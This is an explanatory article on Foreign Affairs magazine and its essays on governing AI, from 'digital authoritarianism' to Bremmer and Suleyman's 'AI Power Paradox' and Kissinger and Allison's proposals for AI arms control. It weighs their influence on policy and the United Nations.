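# Foreign Affairs and its essays on governing AI

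## The magazine, its readers and its first essays on AI

Foreign Affairs is an American magazine of international relations and U.S. foreign policy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organization and think tank founded in 1921, started the magazine in September 1922 and still publishes it. Since 2018 the magazine has run essays on how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the power of states and how governments should respond. Many of the authors have held senior government posts.

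Foreign Affairs publishes six print issues a year and adds articles to its website daily. Guests on its weekly podcast, The Foreign Affairs Interview, have included the former CIA director William J. Burns. The rival magazine Foreign Policy prints four issues a year, according to its *Print magazine eligibility* page, and also runs a website, newsletters and events.

The magazine has no editorial position. Its first editors promised, in a statement that the website ADESP reprints, to support no single cause and to publish writers who would flatly disagree with one another. They wanted to guide American public opinion, and thought that "a broad hospitality to divergent ideas" would do this better than loyalty to one school of thought. In CFR's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Council's chairman wrote that it takes no institutional positions, and its president described the magazine as "editorially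 independent".

The disagreement in Foreign Affairs, though, mostly takes place inside the foreign-policy elite, meaning the current and former officials, advisers, legislators, scholars and executives who shape a country's foreign policy. The magazine asks anyone who submits a manuscript for a note on current and past positions. The authors listed in CFR's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) for the year to June 2026 include the president of Finland, the chancellor of Germany, three former U.S. national security advisers and two former secretaries of state.

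The usual example of the magazine's influence is "The Sources of Soviet Conduct", which the American diplomat George Kennan published under the name "X" in July 1947. The article introduced the public to containment, the doctrine that became the basis of American policy in the Cold War. Kennan had already made the argument inside the government in a long telegram of 1946, so even in this case it is hard to say how much the magazine added.

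### Who reads it

CFR reported that circulation rose to 222,000 in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. Revenue passed $12 million, and the podcast's audience more than doubled. About 55 percent of newsstand sales came from outside the United States. Group subscriptions, which universities and government institutions buy, grew by more than 10 percent for the third year in a row, from a small base.

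CFR gave no figure for the magazine's web traffic. The latest one dates from April 2021, when the magazine counted 1.2 million unique visitors a month and estimated its print readership at 303,000. The website drew about 75,000 visitors a month in 2001, according to *Foreign Affairs Circulation Breaks 160,000*, a CFR press release from later that decade. None of these figures distinguishes senior government officials from students.

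There is less evidence about powerful readers, and it is older. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, said in 1996 that virtually everyone he knew who worked on foreign policy in the government paid attention to the magazine. The research firm Erdos & Morgan used to survey American "thought leaders", a group it estimated at 483,000, about which media they used and found influential. Foreign Affairs ranked fifth in 2002/03, then first in both 2004/05 and the following round. CFR publicized the last result in *Foreign Affairs Again Ranked Most Influential*. These rankings are about twenty years old, and the source for them is CFR, which publishes the magazine and benefits from them.

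A better survey, reported in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), asked a vaguer question. The researchers contacted 3,579 people who had worked on security, trade or development policy under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump, but only 291 (about 8 percent) answered. Asked for up to three main sources of information about international affairs, 87 of them (31 percent) named magazines. Magazines ranked fourth, behind internet news, printed newspapers and the respondents' own professional networks, while 7 percent named podcasts.

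Avey and colleagues did not ask which magazines respondents read. Because the response rate was so low, the sample may also lean towards officials who like answering academics' questions, and they are plausibly the ones who read long essays. The survey closed on January 17, 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and its list of the most important foreign policy issues included cybersecurity but not AI. The survey is therefore decent evidence that former officials read magazines of some kind, but it does not show what they have read on AI.

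### How an essay could change policy

An essay can influence policy by framing a debate, giving people the name and the comparison they use when they argue about a problem. CFR's president has called the magazine one of the Council's most valuable assets "for framing the foreign policy discourse". An essay can also influence policy slowly, through teaching. CFR promotes the magazine to university lecturers, and a student who reads an argument in class may be drafting policy memos fifteen years later.

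An essay's ideas can also enter government when its author takes a post there. Jake Sullivan's "The World After Trump" appeared in the March/April 2018 issue, *Letting Go*, and in 2021 Sullivan became President Biden's national security adviser. Elbridge Colby wrote on nuclear strategy in the November/December 2018 issue, *Do Nuclear Weapons Matter?*, and is now an under secretary of defense. Yet both men had held government posts before they wrote these essays, and both would probably have been candidates for office without them. Such moves are common in Washington, and 29 percent of the officials in the TRIP survey had also worked at a think tank or private foundation.

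Since each of these routes is easy to assert and hard to prove, a claim that an essay mattered should face four questions:

1. Did decision-makers read it? A meeting, a citation in testimony or an official's own account would count. Circulation does not.
2. Did anyone reuse its terms or proposals? Such uptake, in official documents, speeches or other writing, is the easiest evidence to find. It is also easy to overrate, because a phrase can travel without the proposal attached to it.
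3. Were other causes at work? Officials may have reached the same view earlier, or from the same events that prompted the author.
4. Did a decision change? This needs a law, budget, agreement or order that would have looked different without the essay.

CFR's favorite example of the magazine's influence from the past year is "Europe's Next Hegemon", an essay by CFR fellow Liana Fix on the perils of German power. The German press covered it widely, and CFR says that coverage led to a meeting between Fix and Chancellor Friedrich Merz. CFR does not mention anything that Merz did differently afterward.

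### AI and dictatorship, 2018 to 2022

Before ChatGPT, the magazine's essays on AI covered several subjects, including military AI in Paul Scharre's "Killer Apps" (2019) and the power of technology companies in Ian Bremmer's "The Technopolar Moment" (2021). One argument, about dictators, continued throughout the period.

*How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (Wright, 2018) opened the magazine's discussion of AI. Nicholas Wright, a British neurologist who studies AI and politics, thought the public debate covered only two worries, that machines would escape human control and that they would take people's jobs. He added a third, that AI would let governments "monitor, understand, and control" their citizens far more closely than before. This would give authoritarian states, for the first time since the Cold War ended, a plausible alternative to liberal democracy.

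The argument depends on an economic view that most political theorists had held for decades, that a government could either repress its people and stay poor or free them and collect the economic benefits. Some repressive states grew fast for a while, but authoritarian rule tended to end in stagnation. Wright held that with AI, a large and economically advanced country could now let its citizens get rich and still keep them under control. The main example was China, which was using surveillance and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote) against restive populations and building a "social credit system" to score behavior. Several like-minded countries had begun to buy or copy Chinese systems. In a passage that Democracy Digest's *AI prompts new competition* reproduced, Wright compared the coming struggle to the twentieth century's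 contest between democracy, fascism and communism.

Wright wanted democracies to first pass laws at home that limit social control by governments and technology giants and protect privacy and a plural press. Wright also wanted them to use foreign aid to influence how other countries adopt the technology. In a talk based on the essay, which NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018) summarizes, Wright also urged the United States to stay active in setting standards for governing the internet.

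The essay's label, "digital authoritarianism", spread quickly. Eight days after publication, Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* (2018) presented it to a general audience. Taiwan's defense ministry published a Chinese translation of the essay. In January 2019 a white paper by Lewis, Libicki and colleagues (2019), which the Pentagon sponsored and Wright edited, opened with nearly the same claim about AI and the global order as the essay. A. Grynkewich, an officer of the Joint Staff, provided opening remarks; General Alexus Grynkewich is now NATO's supreme commander in Europe.

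The essay does respectably on the first two questions, because military people encountered its argument and its terms reappeared in a white paper written for them. But Wright himself brought the terms there, and the white paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent official policy. Another possible cause is that China's surveillance was in the news anyway. No decision can be traced to the essay.

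Two years later, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright (2020) argued in *The Digital Dictators* that technology helps autocracies last. (This Wright is Joseph, a political scientist.) Democracy Digest quotes their finding that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 since then. They argued that mass protest is now the most significant threat to a typical authoritarian regime. The internet and social media at first made protest easier to organize, but regimes then learned to use the same tools against protesters. According to an extract from the essay published by CNAS (2020), the think tank where Kendall-Taylor works, AI makes this cheap because regimes don't have to pay people to read text messages or follow citizens' movements. Once citizens assume that someone is watching, they change their behavior, and the regime needs less open violence.

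The mechanism is convincing, but the statistic is weaker than it looks. The essay appeared only twenty years after 2000, so a typical span of nearly 25 years must include time in power before digital tools spread. Some of these governments were already good at surviving. The comparison is consistent with technology prolonging dictatorships, but also with the fragile ones having fallen by 2000 and the tough ones remaining. Other research supports part of the mechanism. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a scholarly review of the field, cites a study by Xu Xu which found that more digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression, which reduces what a dictator must spend on buying loyalty. The review also recommends more comparative work and more case studies.

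In 2022, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied with an essay, "Spirals of Delusion". They accepted that autocrats want AI but doubted that it would give them accurate information. Dictators have few honest sources of information, because elections, courts and newspapers do not work freely and subordinates hide bad news. Machine learning has the same problem, even though it seems to bypass those subordinates, because it learns from data that frightened citizens and ambitious officials distort. Its findings then repeat the regime's own assumptions, and when the regime acts on them, it generates more data of the same kind.

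Policing is a simple example of the loop. If officers watch one district more closely, they record more offenses there, and a program that learns from the records sends them back. Farrell, Newman and Wallace acknowledged that democracies suffer from such loops too, but argued that they have more ways to notice and correct the error. They thought the West should take little comfort from a rival's delusions, because a misinformed autocrat with an army is a danger to everyone else. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle*, which cites "The Digital Dictators", similarly argues that the dependence on information technology that strengthens a regime also becomes its "Achilles' heel".

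These authors disagree less than their titles suggest. Wright claimed that AI helps rulers monitor, understand and control. Kendall-Taylor and her coauthors offer evidence about monitoring and control, while Farrell and his coauthors dispute the claim about understanding. A regime could well use cameras and software to break up every protest while it misjudges its economy or a neighbor's will to fight. That regime would last, as "The Digital Dictators" predicts, but it would govern badly. It would not be the plausible alternative to liberal democracy that Wright described, because that alternative has to make people rich as well as obedient. The main question, which none of the three essays settles, is whether surveillance data can replace the information that free citizens supply by voting, publishing and complaining.

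### After ChatGPT

OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the magazine's interest in AI widened. The growth shows in the tables of contents, although less dramatically than one might expect. In July/August 2018 the issue *Which World Are We Living In?* (2018) had no title that named AI. Its lead package offered six descriptions of the world, and the closest was Kevin Drum's "Tech World". (Wright's essay came out that same month on the website. Axios placed it in "the current issue", but it is not in the printed contents.)

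By the fall of 2023, Foreign Affairs had run essays on AI in consecutive print issues. "The AI Power Paradox," by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, appeared in September/October, and "The Coming AI Economic Revolution," by James Manyika and Michael Spence, appeared in the next issue. Manyika, a Google executive, sat on the board of the Council on Foreign Relations until 2025.

After that, AI titles appeared irregularly. *The New Tools of Power* (2025), the November/December issue, had one, "The AI Grand Bargain". The next three issues, *How Strong are the Strongmen?* (2026), *The New American Hegemony* (2026) and *How (Not) To Fight an Economic War* (2026), had none. *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), the July/August issue, had "How to Survive the AI Shock". *The End of The Alliance* (2026), the September/October issue, had "AI and the New Age of Bioweapons" and a review essay on AI and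 the future of humanity. Excluding reviews, three of the 65 titles in these six issues were about AI and eight were about Iran.

Counting titles understates the coverage. It misses Sullivan's "The Tech High Ground", which is about gaining the advantage over China, and everything published only online, where much of the growth has been. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) is about how competition between the United States and China could leave most other countries behind. It appeared on the website in February 2026, midway through the three print issues without an AI title, and by then the site's menu listed AI as a separate topic.

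The newer essays also use terms that the older ones did not need. A model is a program produced by training, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs fit the data. ChatGPT runs on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can download and run it, and recalling it is practically impossible. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models. Much of it comes from advanced chips, which is why export controls, government limits on selling technology abroad, have become a main instrument of American AI policy towards China.

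Two further terms are less settled. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Authors define both terms differently, and an argument about who will reach either one first can depend on the definition used.

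## Bremmer and Suleyman's "The AI Power Paradox"

"The AI Power Paradox", one of the most ambitious plans for governing AI in Foreign Affairs, grew out of an argument about technology companies. In "The Technopolar Moment" (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, claimed that a handful of large companies now rivaled states for influence over world affairs. He uses the term "technopolar order" for a world in which companies hold power once reserved for states.

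The best evidence came in the days after supporters of President Trump stormed the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer recalled that Congress and the courts were powerless and the police acted late. Facebook and Twitter swiftly removed Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Older corporations such as the East India Company also had great political influence, but they worked in physical space and through governments. Technology companies built the digital space where people spend much of their lives, and they write its rules.

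The claim drew skeptical replies, including World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*. Bremmer had already conceded the main objection, that the companies' servers, money and staff all sit in some state's territory, under laws that the state can enforce. A company exercises real power when it removes a president from its website, but a government can tax, break up or close that company. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* noted that Bremmer's forecast was far more mundane than the essay's most alarming scenario, in which company founders push states aside.

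### Why governing AI keeps getting harder

Two years later Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman applied the idea to AI. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was by then running Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi.

Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) begins with the speed of AI. Models improve quickly and cost almost nothing to copy, whereas the European Union needed a decade or more to regulate online platforms, and the United States has still not finished. AI also moves power away from the governments that would have to regulate it. Outside China, a few companies decide what the models can do and who may use them, and only those companies understand most of what they are building. The paradox is that the pace that makes governing AI urgent also makes it harder every year, as the technology gets stronger and governments' position weakens. Rivalry adds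 to the problem, because the United States and China each fear the other's lead more than they fear the technology.

Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that rules negotiated by states alone would fail. They proposed that AI companies attend international summits and sign the agreements, while states keep "final veto power over policy decisions".

This reasoning does not cover a future that Bremmer and Suleyman also allowed for, in which many small developers, helped by open models, overtake the leading companies. Giving today's leaders a seat at the table would then do little good, because there would be too many important developers to include.

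Two months earlier, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, had given a more state-centered account in the magazine. She described the United States, China and the European Union as competing to spread market-driven, state-driven and rights-driven rules for AI. In *How technology is reshaping the world order*, Bradford (2026) grants that the companies have vast influence but adds that they have become "central assets for governments".

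### Five principles and three institutions

Bremmer and Suleyman called the plan's overall aim technoprudentialism. Financial regulators use "macroprudential" rules to watch for dangers to the whole financial system, rather than to any single bank, while trying not to stop growth. Similarly, Bremmer and Suleyman wanted to limit AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation. They set five principles.

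- Governance should be precautionary. Regulators should prevent harm before it happens, and developers should have to prove that their systems are reasonably safe.
- It should be agile, since nobody can write rules in advance for a technology that changes this fast.
- It should be inclusive, with companies, scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups taking part alongside governments.
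- It should be impermeable. The rules must cover every country and every step from making chips to using the finished product, and joining should be easy and leaving expensive.
- It should be targeted, because some risks need only voluntary guidance and others need strict enforcement. Regulators must have direct access to important models to tell which is which.

Agility and impermeability are in tension because a rule that binds every country takes years to negotiate and probably longer to revise. Bremmer and Suleyman did not explain how a universal regime would keep up with AI.

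They proposed at least three institutions. A scientific body would assess AI's progress and risks for governments, as the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. The United States and China would cooperate to slow the spread of dangerous systems, with a third party possibly monitoring advanced chips and data centers. (The authors borrowed this method from arms control, although they rejected nuclear weapons as a general model for AI.)

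The third institution, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond to AI crises. It was based on the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate their responses. The new board would deal directly with companies. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous open model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accepted that this meant "some level of online censorship".

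That power goes well beyond the Financial Stability Board's. The G20 countries created that board in 2009 to monitor systemic risks and warn about them, and it works without a treaty, as the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence notes in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It cannot order a bank to close. To order files removed in any country, a board would need an authority that states have never given their financial regulators.

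Removing a model might not work anyway. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves note that Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its release and that governments can do little to stop a trained model from spreading. Taking a model off the main hosting sites would at most keep it from casual users.

### Checking the numbers

Bremmer and Suleyman write that the compute used to train the most powerful models had increased tenfold every year for ten years, and that current frontier models used "five billion times" as much as the leading models of a decade earlier. The two figures roughly agree, since tenfold annual growth would give a ten-billion-fold increase over ten years, and a five-billion-fold increase corresponds to growth of about 9.3-fold a year. Moore's Law, a doubling every two years, would have given a 32-fold increase over the same period.

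Suleyman explained the calculation at an event in September 2023 (Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*). It starts with a program that DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari video games, which took about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations. Five billion times that is 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4.

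The arithmetic is correct, but starting from the Atari program exaggerates the trend, because that program was small even for its time. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations, or 250 times as many. Measured from AlexNet, compute grew about twenty-million-fold, which is closer to fivefold a year than tenfold. That is still far faster than Moore's Law, so the argument about speed holds.

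Bremmer and Suleyman worried about the speed of AI development, but they still underestimated how quickly open models would catch up. They expected these models to match the frontier after two or three years. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Helen Toner of Georgetown University estimated the lag at two to four years, while Suleyman thought that Chinese models were already just below GPT-4. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind. Once a dangerous ability first appeared, the proposed stability board would now have months, instead of years, before anyone could download a model with it.

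### If one defector can ruin everything

The principle of impermeability depends on a contrast with climate change. Every country that cuts its emissions helps, whatever the others do, but Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI safety is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology, since "a single breakout algorithm could cause untold damage". If that is literally true, it undermines their own plan. Anything short of a universal agreement would be close to worthless, and such an agreement is unlikely because, as they admitted, few powerful groups want to contain AI.

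In practice, governments are far from universal agreement. In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none.

But the premise is too strong, because an agreement can remove most of the risk even if some developers stay out. To use invented numbers, suppose that twenty developers can build a dangerous model and that each has a 2 percent chance per year of letting one loose. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33 percent. If an agreement makes fifteen of them safe and the other five stay out, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10 percent. The real gain would be smaller if the most reckless developers refuse to join, which seems likely, or if those who refuse take customers from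 those who accept the costs of safety. The gain would disappear only if some holdout were certain to cause the disaster anyway.

A partial agreement could also delay a dangerous ability, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips and only a few actors have them. The delay would last only until others caught up, and open models are some months behind, but a few months is enough to fix a good deal of vulnerable software. Many of the harms Bremmer and Suleyman list, such as discrimination and lost jobs, do not depend on a single worst actor. Impermeability is a sensible requirement for a small class of catastrophic risks, but it is too strict as a general principle.

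### A seat for the companies

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that governments must guard against it, that some decisions belong to governments alone, and that states keep the veto, but they proposed no rules on funding, voting or conflicts of interest.

The veto is weaker protection than it sounds. It lets a state block a bad rule, but capture often happens earlier, when companies choose which options and evidence regulators see. It also doesn't help when an industry would prefer no rule, because a veto can only block rules.

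The essay disclosed Suleyman's stake in the question. The byline gives his position at Inflection, and the text mentions that Inflection had signed voluntary safety pledges. Some of the proposals would have cost such a company money, above all the duty to prove that its systems were safe. Others might have helped it, because licensing and mandatory tests burden small rivals most, and the plan's harshest power targeted open models, which competed with Inflection's closed one. Suleyman's stake doesn't make the argument wrong or insincere, but it is a reason to give more weight to the parts that went against his interest and to check the rest against the views of people with less to gain.

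Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who had written a response for the magazine's next issue, complained at the Council on Foreign Relations event that the essay ignored almost a decade of work on AI governance at the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Bremmer replied that the work existed but that national leaders had not made it a priority until AI began to affect things they already cared about, such as the war in Ukraine and relations with China. That is a fair answer on the politics, but Rotenberg's point still weakens the case for giving companies a role in governing AI, since it suggests that governments were less helpless than the essay implied.

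Bremmer had doubts too. He told the same audience that he was "not super comfortable" with companies and governments ruling jointly, and he defended the idea only because he thought there was no time for anything better. By 2025 he was more worried. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* summarizes his follow-up essay in Foreign Affairs, "The Technopolar Paradox", which describes technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state and now try to capture it. His main example was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. If that account is right, the 2023 safeguard has a serious flaw, because a state's veto protects the public only while the state is independent of the companies.

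Meanwhile, a series of AI summits gave companies a weaker form of participation. Britain announced the first in June 2023, before the essay appeared, and held it at Bletchley Park that November. Company executives attended, and leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed their own document. They promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Executives also went to the later summits in Paris and New Delhi. Companies have thus had the access that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted for them, but without the binding obligations that were meant to come with it.

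### From the essay to the United Nations

The best evidence of the essay's influence is at the United Nations, but the UN was already working on AI governance before the essay appeared. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI watchdog in July 2023, a month before publication, as Bremmer and Suleyman reported. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, Guterres traced his interest to his first speech in 2017. The UN had proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020. The idea of copying the climate panel for AI also predates the essay, since Canada and France suggested it in 2018.

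Bremmer soon took a direct part in the UN's work on AI. In September 2023 he and Suleyman attended a UN meeting with at least thirty ministers, and in October Guterres convened the 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Bremmer but not Suleyman, and GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* discloses that Bremmer, its founder, served as a rapporteur. James Manyika of Google was co-chair, and executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony were members, all in a personal capacity.

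In December 2023, four months after the essay was published, the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report suggested "a techno-prudential model", comparable to the macroprudential rules of central banking, to protect against AI's risks to global stability. It also recommended regular expert assessments like the IPCC's. The report clearly adopted both the essay's term and the comparison behind it, but Bremmer sat on the body that wrote the report, so this is little evidence of whether anyone else found the idea useful.

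Although some of its members came from companies, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that the public interest requires binding norms that states enforce, and that any global institution must prevent conflicts of interest. It named the International Labour Organization as a possible inspiration. Employers and workers both have seats there, so workers can offset the employers' influence. Bremmer and Suleyman also invited trade unions but did not say how much weight they would have.

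The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, published in September 2024, was more modest than the essay. It recommended an international scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue. The body also considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, drawing lessons from the Financial Stability Board and others, but decided not to recommend one for the time being. Its members thought the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems might one day change that decision.

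The UN General Assembly set up both the panel and the dialogue by resolution in August 2025, according to Fudan University. The panel has 40 members and first met in March 2026. Its preliminary report, released on July 1 (United Nations, 2026), warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This warning is close to the paradox Bremmer and Suleyman described. A comprehensive report is due in 2027. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel will succeed only if it can combine scientific independence with political legitimacy.

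The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Technology companies took part alongside governments, academics and civil society, as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reported. The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance, according to Zhang (2026), in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*. But in September the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) found no consensus between governments and companies about the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them. By November new co-chairs were preparing a second session, as the Center on International Cooperation noted in a later piece.

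The essay's record on the four tests of influence is mixed. Officials heard the argument, since Bremmer made it to them in person, and its main term reached a UN document. The General Assembly later decided to create a scientific panel much like the one in the essay. But the panel would probably exist without "The AI Power Paradox", because Guterres wanted global oversight of AI before the essay appeared, others had proposed a climate-style panel years earlier, and 38 other people sat on the advisory body.

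Bremmer and Suleyman's most original proposal was the Geotechnology Stability Board, which no government has adopted. The nearest equivalent is a network of national AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, whose members share methods for testing models but cannot order anyone to take a model down.

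## Kissinger and Allison's "The Path to AI Arms Control"

In October 2023, two months after Bremmer and Suleyman had rejected nuclear weapons as a general model for AI, Foreign Affairs published Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), which started from that comparison. Both men knew nuclear policy well. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser and secretary of state, had negotiated the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. He was 100, and died the following month. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor, wrote a classic study of the Cuban missile crisis.

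Kissinger and Allison had spent two years discussing AI with technology industry leaders, and concluded that Washington and Beijing should begin talking about AI's dangers immediately. They used "arms control" broadly, to mean any treaty or tacit understanding in which rivals limit their weapons or the use of them.

### What enemies could agree on

The United States and the Soviet Union each did all they could to get ahead in nuclear weapons, yet they kept finding shared interests. Both wanted to prevent accidents. American engineers invented permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a warhead from working without the right code, and Americans were safer if Soviet warheads had locks too. Both countries also wanted to prevent theft, since terrorists who stole a bomb in one could use it in the other.

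The superpowers also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Allison's *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, sets out their order of preferences. Each would have liked a monopoly, but failing that it preferred two nuclear powers to several, and several to many. So they worked together on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. President Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, and today there are nine.

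Kissinger and Allison pointed to 78 years without a great-power war as the reason to study this history. It is less clear how much arms control contributed. Allison himself credited "good fortune" alongside statecraft, and the odds he quoted imply that luck played a large part. Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war in 1962 at between one in three and even. During the war in Ukraine, the CIA put the odds of a Russian nuclear strike at 50-50. If both estimates were right, the chance of avoiding both was between a quarter and a third. The odds might well have been worse without arms control, but nobody should want to face similar odds with AI.

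### Where the comparison breaks down

Kissinger and Allison named three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. First, governments built the bomb, but companies are building AI, and intense competition will lead them to give too little weight to the national interest. Second, satellites and inspectors can count warheads, but AI is digital, and outsiders can hardly observe its development or use. Third, AI is advancing too fast for long negotiations.

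The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests came 18 years after Hiroshima, the Nonproliferation Treaty 23 years after and the first missile treaties 27 years after. If the first AI treaty came 18 years after the release of ChatGPT, it would arrive in 2040. Kissinger and Allison wanted limits before countries built AI into their security systems, and cited experts who thought machines might begin to set their own objectives within five years.

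In 2023 Kissinger and Allison wrote that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as significant as the similarities. A year later Allison thought the differences mattered more, though he still defended talks with China against strategists who considered them futile.

Three more drastic proposals were circulating in 2023. Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global body to control it. Kissinger and Allison dismissed all three because leading states would have to give up some of their sovereignty and would not do so. The precedent was the plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946, under which the United States would have handed its bombs to an international authority and no country could have built its own. The Soviet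 Union rejected it. Kissinger and Allison wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

The essay's "never" is too strong, because Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser. But that exception partly supports the essay's argument. The United States still had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons program.

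The argument works against a world authority but less well against a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a world authority forcing them to, and the halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed. A pause in AI could still fail because a training run is much harder for a rival to detect than a nuclear explosion.

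### From a commission to an agency

Kissinger and Allison proposed a sequence of steps, beginning at home:

1. Each company that develops new models or has the computing capacity to train them would set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of its work.
2. The president and Congress would create a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.
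3. Biden and Xi would talk privately, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he saw the risks, what his country was doing about catastrophic uses and how it kept its companies from exporting danger.
4. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise the two leaders. The model was Track II diplomacy, in which experts from rival countries meet without formally representing their governments.
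5. Later, countries with advanced AI programs would negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

The last step is hard to reconcile with their objection to a world authority. The IAEA mostly avoids that objection because it requires little of the great powers. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian material to make them, while the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty keep their arsenals and choose which civilian sites to open. A similar AI agency could inspect everyone except the United States and China, which build the most capable models. If it inspected them too, they would have to accept the kind of intrusion that Kissinger and Allison said great powers refuse.

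Great powers do sometimes accept inspectors when they can send their own in return. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's missile bases. But that deal involved only two states and came 42 years after Hiroshima, and Kissinger and Allison did not say whether they had anything similar in mind. A global agency has poor prospects for now in any case. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

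### Copying, containing and checking

Bremmer and Suleyman rejected the nuclear model because AI is far easier than a bomb to develop, steal and copy, and because private companies control it. Kissinger and Allison conceded the point about private companies. The ease of developing and copying AI is the more serious objection, because it weakens the shared interest in stopping the spread. Neither superpower offered warheads to anyone who wanted them, whereas Chinese companies gain users by publishing open-weight models. Monitoring chips and data centers, which Bremmer and Suleyman themselves suggested, partly answers this objection because it could at least delay new abilities.

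*AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published in The Strategist in the week of the San Francisco summit, raised a different objection. The article said it seemed "an unlikely proposition" that Washington could persuade China to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while US export controls kept advanced chips from China.

The Cold War is a partial precedent for restricting chip exports while negotiating an AI agreement. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the years they negotiated the nuclear treaties. But those restrictions could not keep nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union, which already had them, whereas the chip controls target the technology that an AI agreement would cover.

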